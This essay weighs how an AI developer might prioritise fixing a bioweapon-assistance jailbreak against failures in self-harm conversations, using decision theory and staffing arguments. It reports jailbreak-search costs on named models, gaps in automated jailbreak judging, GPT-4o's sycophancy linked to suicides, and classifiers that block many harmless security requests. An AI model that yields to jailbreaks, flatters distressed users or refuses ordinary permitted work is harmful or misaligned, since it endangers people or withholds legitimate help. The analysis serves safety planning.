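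*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates an increase of similar size by modeling the steps in an attack. In its scenario, AI lets many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan its use. This raises the annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

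All these figures cover the effect of AI as a whole, but A is one fault in one model. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, counting each epidemic as 100,000 deaths. If A accounted for 1% of that increase, it would cause 12 expected deaths a year, close to the 10 in the invented queue. If it accounted for more than 2.5%, it would rank ahead of B. None of the surveys estimates that share, so a developer would have to judge how much its own model adds to what attackers can get elsewhere.

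### What it costs to get past the safeguards

The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This reduction depends on both measures, and on the jailbreak protection working.

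That protection varies widely. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester on four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. They estimate that random search would find one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that it would probably cost more than $14,000 to find one on either model by this method, if one exists.

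If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three implies that as many as 3 in 1,000 of all combinations still might. With more than 100 million possible combinations, up to roughly 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone cause harm.

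Biology matters most for A, and the results there are less alarming but also less certain. The cheapest universal jailbreak, at $24, was for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement describes a $58 attack on that model that worked in every field, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for it in biology. However, people who checked a sample of the automated judge's decisions found that it had missed 33% of the successful biology attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. The judge did record ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so it doesn't miss them all, but its failure to record any on Grok 4.5 is only weak evidence that none exist.

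These results suggest that a determined attacker will very probably get past a poorly protected model's safeguards. The probability of catastrophe then depends almost entirely on how many people try and what they can do with the answers. Because the safeguards are so easy to get past, a record without incidents could also end quickly, which is one reason some rating schemes include a score for how easy a fault is to discover. The results justify a lower estimate for the two stronger models, though Timm and colleagues don't say how much lower.

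The tests also affect the value of a fix. If an attacker refused by one model can get similar help from a weaker one, hardening the first model prevents less harm than its developer would calculate from its own records.

### When silence is evidence of safety

The absence of incidents is strong evidence that a harm is rare if the harm had many chances to occur and the developer would have noticed it. Suppose the developer repairs B, checks the next million conversations about self-harm with a reliable method, and finds no bad replies. The upper bound is then three bad replies in a million conversations. At the earlier rate of one death per 1,000 bad replies, that is at most 0.003 expected deaths a year, so the developer can remove B from the queue.

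How much an absence of incidents shows depends largely on coverage. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% have answered, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. Similarly, finding no incidents is stronger evidence that they are rare when a developer screens nearly every conversation than when it waits for complaints.

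For A, an absence of incidents is useful evidence mainly when the developer knows that capable people tried and failed. If 1,000 separate attempts by skilled testers all fail after a fix, the success rate per attempt is probably below 3 in 1,000 for attackers who are no better than the testers and use similar methods. A year without a known attack is much weaker evidence, because there may have been no serious attempts, or someone may have succeeded and still be preparing. After such a year, the developer should barely change its estimate. It should also restart the count when it releases a more capable model, gives more people access or learns of a new kind of jailbreak, because the earlier results no longer apply to the risk it faces.

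## Very small probabilities of very large harm

Better evidence would narrow the range of estimates for finding A, the help with a biological weapon, but it wouldn't end the dispute over which rule to use. If the developer knew the exact annual probability that A leads to a million deaths, and it was tiny, lexical priority would still put A first. Ranking by expected harm would do so only if a million deaths were enough to offset the low probability. Both rules give strange answers when the numbers are extreme, and most of the work explaining why comes from philosophers and economists writing about other subjects.

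### When any chance of catastrophe comes first

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), examines moral theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and shooting him is the only way to save them. The theory in the example forbids killing him if he is causing the danger by accident, but nobody knows whether he is. The rescuers therefore have to decide how sure they must be that it is not an accident before they shoot.

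In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) finds the same difficulty in every kind of lexical priority. He considers three ways to handle uncertainty.

If any chance of catastrophe above zero gives a fix automatic priority, cutting a one-in-a-trillion annual risk of a million deaths outranks saving ten people for certain, although it prevents only a millionth of an expected death a year. Almost every finding would also fall into the top category, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. One of the insults in D, for example, could conceivably push an embittered virologist into mass murder. The developer would then rank all four findings by their remote chances of catastrophe, and the ten deaths a year caused by B would affect the ranking only when those chances were equal.

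If the rule requires certainty, it never applies, because nobody is certain that A or any other finding will kill a million people.

Formalising the rule doesn't remove the problem. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* first considers treating the worst outcome as infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so a medicine with a 20% chance of killing the patient ranks no worse than one with a 1% chance. The paper then gives each outcome two scores, such as deaths and headaches, and compares the second scores only when the first are equal. This ranks the medicines correctly, but the smallest difference in the risk of death still overrides any number of headaches, just as the smallest difference in the risk of catastrophe would override B.

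### Ten findings below the threshold

Huemer's remaining option is to set a threshold, for example by giving priority only to findings whose annual probability of causing mass death is above 1 in a million. A, at 1 in 100,000, would qualify, but the one-in-a-trillion risk wouldn't.

Suppose the red team reports ten findings, each with a probability of 2 in 10 million. None reaches the threshold, so all ten can wait behind B. Yet together they carry a risk of about 2 in a million, twice the threshold for automatic priority. Huemer objects that such a rule permits each decision on its own but forbids the combination, even though the decisions don't affect one another.

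The order would also depend on how engineers file their reports. If they split A into 50 separate jailbreaks with equal shares of the risk, each would have a probability of 2 in 10 million, and A would lose its priority without becoming any safer. Martin Smith describes a similar case in which someone wants to give a friend a headache pill from a pile of 10 million, ten of them poisoned, and ignores any outcome less likely than 2 in 10 million. If "a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 10 in 10 million and the person can't ignore it. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, all ten fall below the threshold. If each harmless pill is also a separate outcome, every outcome is negligible and the person has no basis for a decision.

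### Replies on behalf of the threshold

One reply is to apply the threshold to the total risk from all open findings. The ten findings then qualify together, so splitting A makes no difference.

Huemer rejects this kind of reply because it would require criminal courts to close. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to run more than a certain risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the risk is a thousandth of that limit. Over millions of trials, the total risk would still far exceed the limit.

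This objection is weaker against a repair queue, because a developer can remove risks from the total by fixing them. In the example, five fixes would bring the total down to 1 in a million, and the developer could then rank the other five findings by expected harm. Oddly, the fifth fix would still have absolute priority over B and the sixth would have none, though both remove the same amount of risk.

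The developer would also have to decide whose findings to count, a problem Huemer raises for juries. If a company includes its rivals' models, a rival's careless release could move one of the company's own minor findings to the top of the queue. If it counts only its own models, a company with twenty models must be stricter about each than a company with one.

Another reply limits the risk that any one person may face. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war in several ways. One is to shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Another is to let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because each resident's risk is only 10%. In the repair queue, a per-person limit would protect people who receive bad replies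 about self-harm, not the people threatened by A, which is the opposite of what those who want A fixed first intend. Spread over 8 billion people, A's expected deaths amount to a risk of about 1 in 800 million each, while a person who receives a bad reply about self-harm faces a risk of 1 in 1,000.

Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a well-maintained car would need one, but drawing a poisoned pill at random would not, even if the outcome is divided into ten separate pills. A developer might say that mass murder caused by an insult would need an extraordinary explanation, while an attack by someone the model had given working instructions would need much less explanation.

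This solves the problem of splitting, but it means that a one-in-10-million chance of a poisoned pill always counts, while an equally likely car crash can be ignored. Engineers would also have to agree on how much explanation an attack needs, which may be no easier than estimating its probability. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson have raised three further objections. Smith replies to them and suggests modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

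Huemer prefers to give up infinite weights. If a catastrophe that is certain to happen has a large but finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of that catastrophe has the weight *p* × *W*. However large a developer makes *W*, B will still go first if the probability is low enough. But if *W* is enormous, a minute probability can decide the order again.

### The charge of fanaticism

Philosophers call this feature of expected value *fanaticism*. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that a gamble with any chance of success, however small, is better than a certain modest benefit if the prize is large enough. Wilkinson imagines a donor who could spend $2,000 on bednets and save one person from malaria, or on speculative physics research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if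 its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and most people find that absurd.

Whether the repair queue is open to the charge of fanaticism depends on what the developer counts as harm. A finding with a one-in-a-trillion annual chance of killing all 8 billion people alive causes 0.008 expected deaths a year. That is less than the 0.02 from insults, so the finding ranks lower and the charge doesn't apply. But if the developer also counts people who would never be born, and puts the loss from human extinction at 10 quadrillion lives, the expected loss from the same finding is 10,000 lives a year, and it ranks far above B.

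Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but argues that every alternative is worse. He doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

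One of his arguments proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion people seems better than saving one person for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of success is below 1 in a million, and further steps can make it as low as anyone likes. If each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, someone has to say that at some step no increase in the number saved could make up for a tiny loss of probability.

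A common way to resist letting very small probabilities of very large harm decide the ranking is to put a ceiling on value, so that each additional life adds less and less. Wilkinson objects that the right choice would then depend on events the choice can't affect. The value of an additional life would depend on how much value the world already contains, including what happened in ancient Egypt, so a developer would need to study ancient Egypt before ranking fixes A and B.

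His arguments assume that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it. They also don't show that any particular small probability deserves attention, because the harm must still be large enough to make up for the low probability. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the choice more neutrally. Every theory must be reckless about tiny probabilities, be timid about them, or give up the principle that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. They extend the problem to bad outcomes, so no formula for ranking repairs can escape it entirely. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* suggests leaving some of these comparisons open, which would let a developer make the repairs in either order.

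### Setting small probabilities to zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, takes the timid side and proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's reasons is that we live only once. A gambler who could repeat a long-odds bet forever would eventually come out ahead, but a person with one short life will probably lose.

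Wilkinson replies that this reasoning suits a person's own life better than moral decisions, because what happens in the world depends on countless people's choices. The overall risk from AI likewise depends on the choices of many developers. If 100 models each carry a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of catastrophe for 50 years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%, even though each developer could correctly believe that its own models were very unlikely to cause one.

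Setting small probabilities to zero also brings back the problem of the ten findings. A cut-off of 1 in a million would set all ten to zero, though together they cause 2 expected deaths a year. The developer would fix the insults before any of the ten, even if each finding took only a day to fix. Barrington (2022) likewise argues in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring even very remote possibilities has drawbacks, partly because the result depends on how someone divides them up.

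It is also unclear where the cut-off belongs. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the risk of crossing a road once without looking at very roughly 8 in a million, and people don't consider it fanatical to look. By that standard, A's 1 in 100,000 is within the range that people ordinarily take seriously. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that wearing a seatbelt is reasonable because it takes little effort and reduces a larger overall risk, but that it doesn't follow that people should make any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit. This is a reason to look closely at the 30 weeks that fixing A would take.

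Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small probabilities that are known chances, such as the chance of winning a lottery, from those that express low confidence that the world works in a certain way. A's probability is mostly of the second kind, because it comes from multiplying experts' guesses. A developer might reasonably ignore a guess of one in a trillion, since nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish it from zero. But the same evidence may also be too poor to distinguish it from one in a million, and then setting it to zero would be reckless. Discarding a small probability is safer when there is good evidence that it is small.

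### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

So far the disaster has had a fixed size, a million deaths. If its size is uncertain too, the expected loss can be unbounded, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He called this result the dismal theorem. Someone with limited data can't be sure how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for this doubt gives the bell curve a fat tail, which makes extreme outcomes more likely. Weitzman also used the common economic assumption that as people's consumption approaches zero, each further loss hurts more, without limit. Harm can then grow faster than probability falls. More data would help, but no finite amount would remove the problem.

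Suppose the annual chance that A causes at least a million deaths is still 1 in 100,000, but the toll could be higher, with each tenfold increase ten times less likely. The annual chance of at least 10 million deaths is then 1 in a million, the chance of at least 100 million is 1 in 10 million, and so on. Each tenfold range of deaths adds the same amount, about 23 expected deaths a year, so the total would grow without limit if the number of possible victims did. The world's population limits it to about 100 expected deaths a year, which is ten times the original figure and puts A well ahead of B.

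William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. Otherwise, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works. He also found the assumption of limitless harm implausible, because a society that believed it would give up nearly everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin.

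Nordhaus's reply fits A well if the developer counts only people now alive, because the harm then has a natural limit. But Weitzman's warning about the shape of the tail still matters. If each tenfold increase in deaths is a hundred times less likely rather than ten times, A causes about 20 expected deaths a year instead of 100. That is 0.67 expected deaths a year per week of work, so B, at 1, stays first. The ranking depends on how quickly the probability falls between a million deaths and a billion, and nobody has data on that range.

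### Counting large losses more than in proportion

A middle course gives large disasters additional weight but keeps the weight finite. The developer raises the deaths in each event to a power slightly above 1 before multiplying by the probability:

*weighted harm = annual probability × (deaths per event)¹·²*

For A, a million to the power 1.2 is about 15.8 million, and multiplying by 1 in 100,000 gives 158. For B, each event causes one death, and 1 to any power is 1, so B stays at 10. Per week of work, A now scores 5.3 and B scores 1.

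The exponent has a large effect on the annual probability above which A ranks ahead of B per week of work. The last column below gives this threshold.

| Exponent | Weighted harm of A | A goes first above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 30 in a million |
| 1.1 | 40 | 7.5 in a million |
| 1.2 | 158 | 1.9 in a million |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 0.03 in a million |

At the original probability, an exponent of 1.08 is enough to put A first. Unlike lexical priority, the formula puts B first when A is unlikely enough. With an exponent of 1.2, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a million deaths has a weight of 0.000016, which is too small to delay any important fix.

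A developer needs a reason to use an exponent. One possible reason is that a large disaster causes further deaths, for instance when hospitals collapse. To justify an exponent of 1.2, a disaster that kills one million people at first would have to cause 14.8 million more deaths. If experts believe this, the further deaths belong in the estimate of harm, where others can question the number. Applying the exponent as well would count them twice.

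A developer might also use an exponent because it distrusts its probability estimates. For A, an exponent of 1.2 has the same effect as multiplying the probability by 16. But the exponent makes the same correction for every disaster of a given size, regardless of how good the evidence is, so a developer who thinks its estimates are too low should correct them directly.

A large enough disaster might also do damage that a death toll doesn't count, such as ending a society's ability to recover. That would justify extra weight near the point where recovery becomes doubtful, but not a curve that starts adding weight at two deaths. Even a million people are only about 1 in 8,000 of the world's population.

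That leaves the value judgement that deaths in a disaster are worse than the same number of separate deaths. Some people hold this view, but it is hard to defend to the families of people who die because of B. With an exponent of 1.2, each death in an attack that kills a million people counts almost 16 times as much as one death from B. Wilkinson assumes that an additional life always has the same value, and on that view the exponent should be 1. The judgement also requires someone to define what counts as a single event, because two attacks that kill 500,000 people each have a combined weight of 13.8 million, while one attack that kills a million has a weight of 15.8 million.

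The formula also shrinks very small harms. Each false answer in C is as bad as a ten-millionth of a death, and an exponent of 1.2 reduces the combined weight of all 50 million from 5 to 0.2. A developer who doesn't intend this should apply the exponent only to events that kill more than one person. The developer should also publish the ranking at an exponent of 1 alongside the weighted one, because a small change in the exponent can change the ranking. If A's probability were 1 in a million, B would come first at an exponent of 1.2, but A would come first at 1.3.

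## Whether the two kinds of harm draw on the same effort

In the comparisons so far, one team works on one finding at a time, so every week spent on finding A (the help with a biological weapon) delays finding B (the self-harm conversations) by a week. In practice, fixes need several kinds of work, and two fixes compete only if they need the same people, computers or training run and there isn't enough capacity for both.

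Suppose A's 30 weeks consist of 20 weeks in which biosecurity experts write tests and check answers, then 10 weeks of engineering and training. B's 10 weeks consist of six weeks of similar work by clinicians, then four of engineering and training. Both groups of experts can start on the same day. The engineers start on B in week 6 and finish it in week 10, ten weeks before A is ready for them. The last column gives the expected deaths from A and B until both are fixed, at a rate of 10 a year each.

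| Arrangement | A fixed in week | B fixed in week | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team, A first | 30 | 40 | 13.5 |
| One team, B first | 40 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Separate experts, shared engineers | 30 | 10 | 7.7 |

In the last row, a developer can rank A above B without delaying B. The ranking matters again if both fixes reach the engineers on the same day. Doing A first then results in about 1.2 more expected deaths than doing B first, compared with almost 4 more when a single team does everything.

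*Displacement* means that work on one finding takes people or computing that the other needed, so the other finishes later. A shortage alone does not show displacement. If a developer has too few clinicians, B waits, but it would wait just as long if the red team had never found A.

### Specialists

Specialists are the hardest resource to move between the two kinds of harm. OpenAI has recently consulted over 80 licensed experts, in addition to the 170 mental health professionals who advised it in 2025, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. They helped build a test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. A psychiatrist doing that work couldn't swap jobs with a virologist who judges whether instructions for growing a virus would succeed.

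Both groups cost money, which a company can move freely, but the sums are probably small. If each of the 170 professionals had worked for 40 hours at $200 an hour, they would have cost about $1.4 million in total, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

Fixes therefore compete for specialists mostly within their own field. A second biological finding would delay A because the same few experts would have to assess both, and a new fault in conversations about eating disorders might delay B. A rule that ranks A against B would not settle either conflict.

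### Human reviewers

In September 2026, Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to describe how people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for this, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. They read anonymised excerpts, summarise what the user wanted, and rate several possible replies from 1 to 7. One aim is to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Several of the lawsuits over suicides blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, so this work may reduce the harm from B. Moving the contractors to A would achieve little, because people hired to rate tone and helpfulness can't assess a laboratory protocol.

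This work also reduces users' privacy. OpenAI removes names, addresses and other identifying details before the contractors see a conversation, but it acknowledged to Cox's publication, 404 Media, that its filter can miss some. The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for ordinary consumer accounts.

Investigators are easier to share. One member of OpenAI's Intelligence & Investigations staff works on misuse of AI by groups in China, according to speaker notes OpenAI (2026) published for a June event on foreign influence. Someone who can trace a propaganda network through its accounts could probably also investigate a user who threatens violence or keeps asking about pathogens. If there are too few investigators, these cases compete for their time.

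In 2026 the Observer and its owner, Tortoise Media, investigated a backlog of reviews at OpenAI and the size of the team that handles them. A backlog is evidence that reviewers' time is scarce. Showing that some cases displaced others would also require knowing which cases the reviewers took first and which waited as a result.

The effect of review order depends on the mix of cases. Suppose reviewers can read 800 alerts a day and receive 1,000, of which 50 concern weapons and 950 concern self-harm or violence. If they always read the weapons alerts first, they still have time for 750 of the others. If they read the weapons alerts last, they read 800 of the others and none about weapons. Strict priority for weapons means the team reads 50 fewer of the other alerts a day, about 6% of its capacity. But if a badly tuned filter raised the number of weapons alerts to 500, most of them false, the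 same rule would leave time for only 300 of the others. As long as priority alerts are few, strict priority delays other work far less in a review queue, where each alert takes minutes, than in a repair queue where A takes 30 weeks.

The outcome in the best-known case depended on OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police, not on the number of reviewers. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed violent messages from a user who later became the suspect in a deadly school shooting in Canada, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had suspended the account but decided that the messages did not meet its standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Because staff had read the messages and argued about them, the case is not evidence of a backlog or of displacement by work on catastrophic risks. A lower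 threshold might have led to a referral, but it would also have given investigators more cases to prepare for the police.

### Computing for monitoring

Computing power is much easier to reassign than people. A developer can use the same processor to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour one day and to help train it to answer distressed users the next.

Constantin describes OpenAI's new monitoring, which has an overhead of roughly 20%, as classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token, the word or word fragment the model produces at each step. Monitoring uses about one-sixth of the total computing, slightly less than the article's "fifth of the machine", because it adds 20 units to every 100 that the work itself takes.

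The monitoring is meant to catch models that behave dangerously, but it can also delay B. OpenAI's requirement covers all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a training run meant to improve such a model's replies about self-harm would need the monitoring too. If OpenAI had no spare computing power, a four-week run would take 4.8 weeks, and at the rate invented for B, the delay would add about 0.15 expected deaths.

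Displacement could happen that way, but the 20% figure doesn't show that it has. OpenAI could get the computing power by buying more, training a smaller model or postponing a new product. OpenAI's choice among these matters more to B than the size of the overhead.

### Training runs

Fixes for the two kinds of harm are most likely to compete for space in the training run. Clinicians and biosecurity experts can prepare their examples separately, but if both fixes change how the model behaves, both sets of examples may have to go into the same run. There is usually room for both before the run starts, but a fix that arrives afterwards may have to wait for the next run.

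In the example where B's clinicians finish in week 6 and A's experts finish in week 20, the developer might plan to start training runs in weeks 12 and 24. If the first run starts on time, it includes B, and A waits until week 24. If managers hold the first run until A is ready, A's training starts four weeks sooner and B's starts eight weeks later. Holding the run prevents about 0.8 expected deaths from A and adds about 1.5 from B. Lexical priority requires the managers to hold it anyway. A developer who ranks by expected harm would hold it only if A's annual probability were above 2 in 100,000, twice the original figure.

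A developer can avoid much of this conflict by putting A's first fix outside the model, for instance in a separate filter that screens requests, which engineers can update without waiting for a training run. B is harder to fix that way because it needs a better reply, while a filter can only block a bad one or send the user to another source of help.

A safety problem can also stop training for everyone. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for about two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest frontier run on hold. Training that prepares a model for release presumably includes training on how it should talk to users. If so, a pause prompted by security fears also delayed improvements for frequent harms. This is the closest thing to displacement that OpenAI has disclosed, but it doesn't prove displacement, because there seems to be no public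 record of a particular fix reaching users later as a result. In the invented queue, a two-week delay to B would add about 0.4 expected deaths.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this, and Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) sets out both accounts. According to the newspaper, the team closed at the end of July, and senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

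Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI reduced its work on catastrophic risks. Nothing in either account suggests that staff moved to work on self-harm or misinformation, and the episode doesn't show that work on one kind of harm displaced work on the other or that the two compete for limited staff.

The reorganisation could still affect future conflicts. A separate team has its own staff and list of work, which protects both from other demands, as a reserved share of engineering time would. A biosecurity specialist inside a larger team may have to compete for engineers with colleagues who work on everyday faults. But a manager who oversees both kinds of work can see that B is ready for a training run and A is not. The effect depends on who decides between two groups that want the same engineers, which OpenAI's statement doesn't cover.

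### Harmless requests that users lose

A developer can also put a catastrophic finding first without taking any time from B, by passing the cost to users. Anthropic explains how this works for Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers screen requests about cybersecurity. The company sorts these requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station. The classifiers should block all of it.
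- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing a working attack on a known flaw. Security professionals do this legitimately, but Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning for publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security updates. The classifiers aren't meant to block this, though they sometimes do.

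Anthropic uses the term *safety margin* for the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. When the margin is wide, a request must look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models had.

Suppose, using invented figures, that users send a million cybersecurity requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A narrow margin blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while a wide margin blocks 99% and 5%. The wide margin blocks 90 more dangerous requests a day and about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 440 harmless requests for each additional dangerous one. If each mistaken block wastes five minutes, the wide margin wastes about 3,300 more hours of users' time a day, though changing the threshold might take an engineer only an afternoon.

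None of those hours would appear in the developer's repair queue, so the fix seems to take almost no effort. But some of the blocked users are defenders looking for flaws in their own software, and if they give up, the flaws stay open for attackers to find. Anthropic doesn't try to block everything in cybersecurity because it accepts that the tools serve both attackers and defenders. The developer should include these harms to users in the "cost of the fix" when it ranks findings. It can also reduce those harms later, for example by verifying security professionals and giving them wider access.

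The margin doesn't directly displace work on B, because these classifiers cover only cybersecurity and exclude even fraud without malware. But precautions against both kinds of harm still use up users' limited patience with refusals. A wide margin can also defeat its own purpose when the subject is self-harm. A programmer whose request is refused can rephrase it or open another tool, but someone in distress may stop asking for help.

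### Fixes that help with both

Some fixes reduce both kinds of harm, so the two don't always compete for effort. Safeguards that stay reliable in long conversations, where OpenAI's are known to weaken, would protect a distressed person who talks to the model all night. They should also make it harder for an attacker to get past the model's refusals over dozens of messages.

A strict rule can undervalue such a fix. Suppose a developer must choose between two 12-week projects. The first prevents 4 expected deaths a year from A, and the second prevents 3 from A and 4 from B. A developer who ranks by expected harm picks the second, which prevents 7 in total. Under lexical priority, the developer must pick the first because it prevents more deaths from A, and deaths from B count only when projects tie on A. A developer who lists findings one by one, each with its own fix, may never notice the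 second project.

Not every broad fix reduces both kinds of harm. OpenAI says that GPT-5 is less than a third as sycophantic as its predecessor, according to Digital Trends. A model that is less eager to agree should be safer for someone with delusions (B) and less likely to confirm false information (C). Less sycophancy has no obvious effect on a person who wants a weapon and doesn't need the model's approval.

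### The size of the safety budget

Developers also choose how much safety work to do in total. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage had left OpenAI, where he led a team that prepared the company and society for highly capable AI. Brundage warned that developers were cutting corners both on preventing biased or false outputs and on preventing catastrophes. If he was right, the larger problem was that both efforts had too few engineers, and moving engineers from one to the other would not have fixed it.

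In August 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which displaced product development. The move could have helped with both kinds of harm at once, because better security makes it harder for someone to steal a dangerous model and better privacy protects ordinary users. It suggests that a developer can assign more engineers to this work within weeks when it wants to.

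If the single-team example had a second team, the two teams would fix A in week 30 and B in week 10. That would prevent about 1.9 more expected deaths than one team doing B first, and 5.8 more than one team doing A first. With only one team, doing B first instead of A first prevents just under 4. Someone who cares about B may therefore do more good by asking for another team than by arguing that A should wait.

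Adding staff won't always let a developer work on both kinds of harm at once. A product engineer can build a filter but can't check a virology answer, and hiring people who can takes months. More staff also won't help a fix that has just missed a training run. An engineer who has to choose between A and B now can't set the company's budget, so the developer still needs a rule for which fix comes first.

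### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

Some critics argue more broadly that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harms it causes now, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how much various risks worried them.

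The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. This is good evidence that the public does not have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two, at least in the short time between reading a headline and answering a survey. In all the groups, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

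Hoes and Gilardi's results are much weaker evidence about companies. A reader can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but an engineer who spends a week on A can't spend the same week on B. Public concern may influence budgets through customers, lawsuits and legislators, but Hoes and Gilardi did not measure any of those. A direct test would compare how long findings like B stayed open before and after a developer received many findings like A at once, and record which people, computing or training run each fix was waiting for. Developers have the records to do this, but none appears to have published such a comparison.

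## Rating schemes that combine severity and likelihood

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to a leading AI model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the episode. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is very good at cyberattacks. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the safeguards and apparently extracted information useful for such attacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including those living in the United States. This was the first time the government had used its export control powers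 to restrict an AI model. Anthropic then cut off all public access.

Anthropic called the fault "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the evidence for it was only verbal. The administration stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Both could be true, since a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous and a credible partner can report a minor fault. Neither description shows what the jailbreak would let an attacker do that was impossible before, or how much skill it would take.

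Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that on 30 June Anthropic announced it was restoring Fable 5 and proposed that the industry agree on a way to rate jailbreaks. Rating schemes like this combine severity with some measure of likelihood, so they offer a compromise between ranking fixes by expected harm and putting catastrophic findings first.

### Anthropic's draft scale

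Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and assessors score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level answers, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them.
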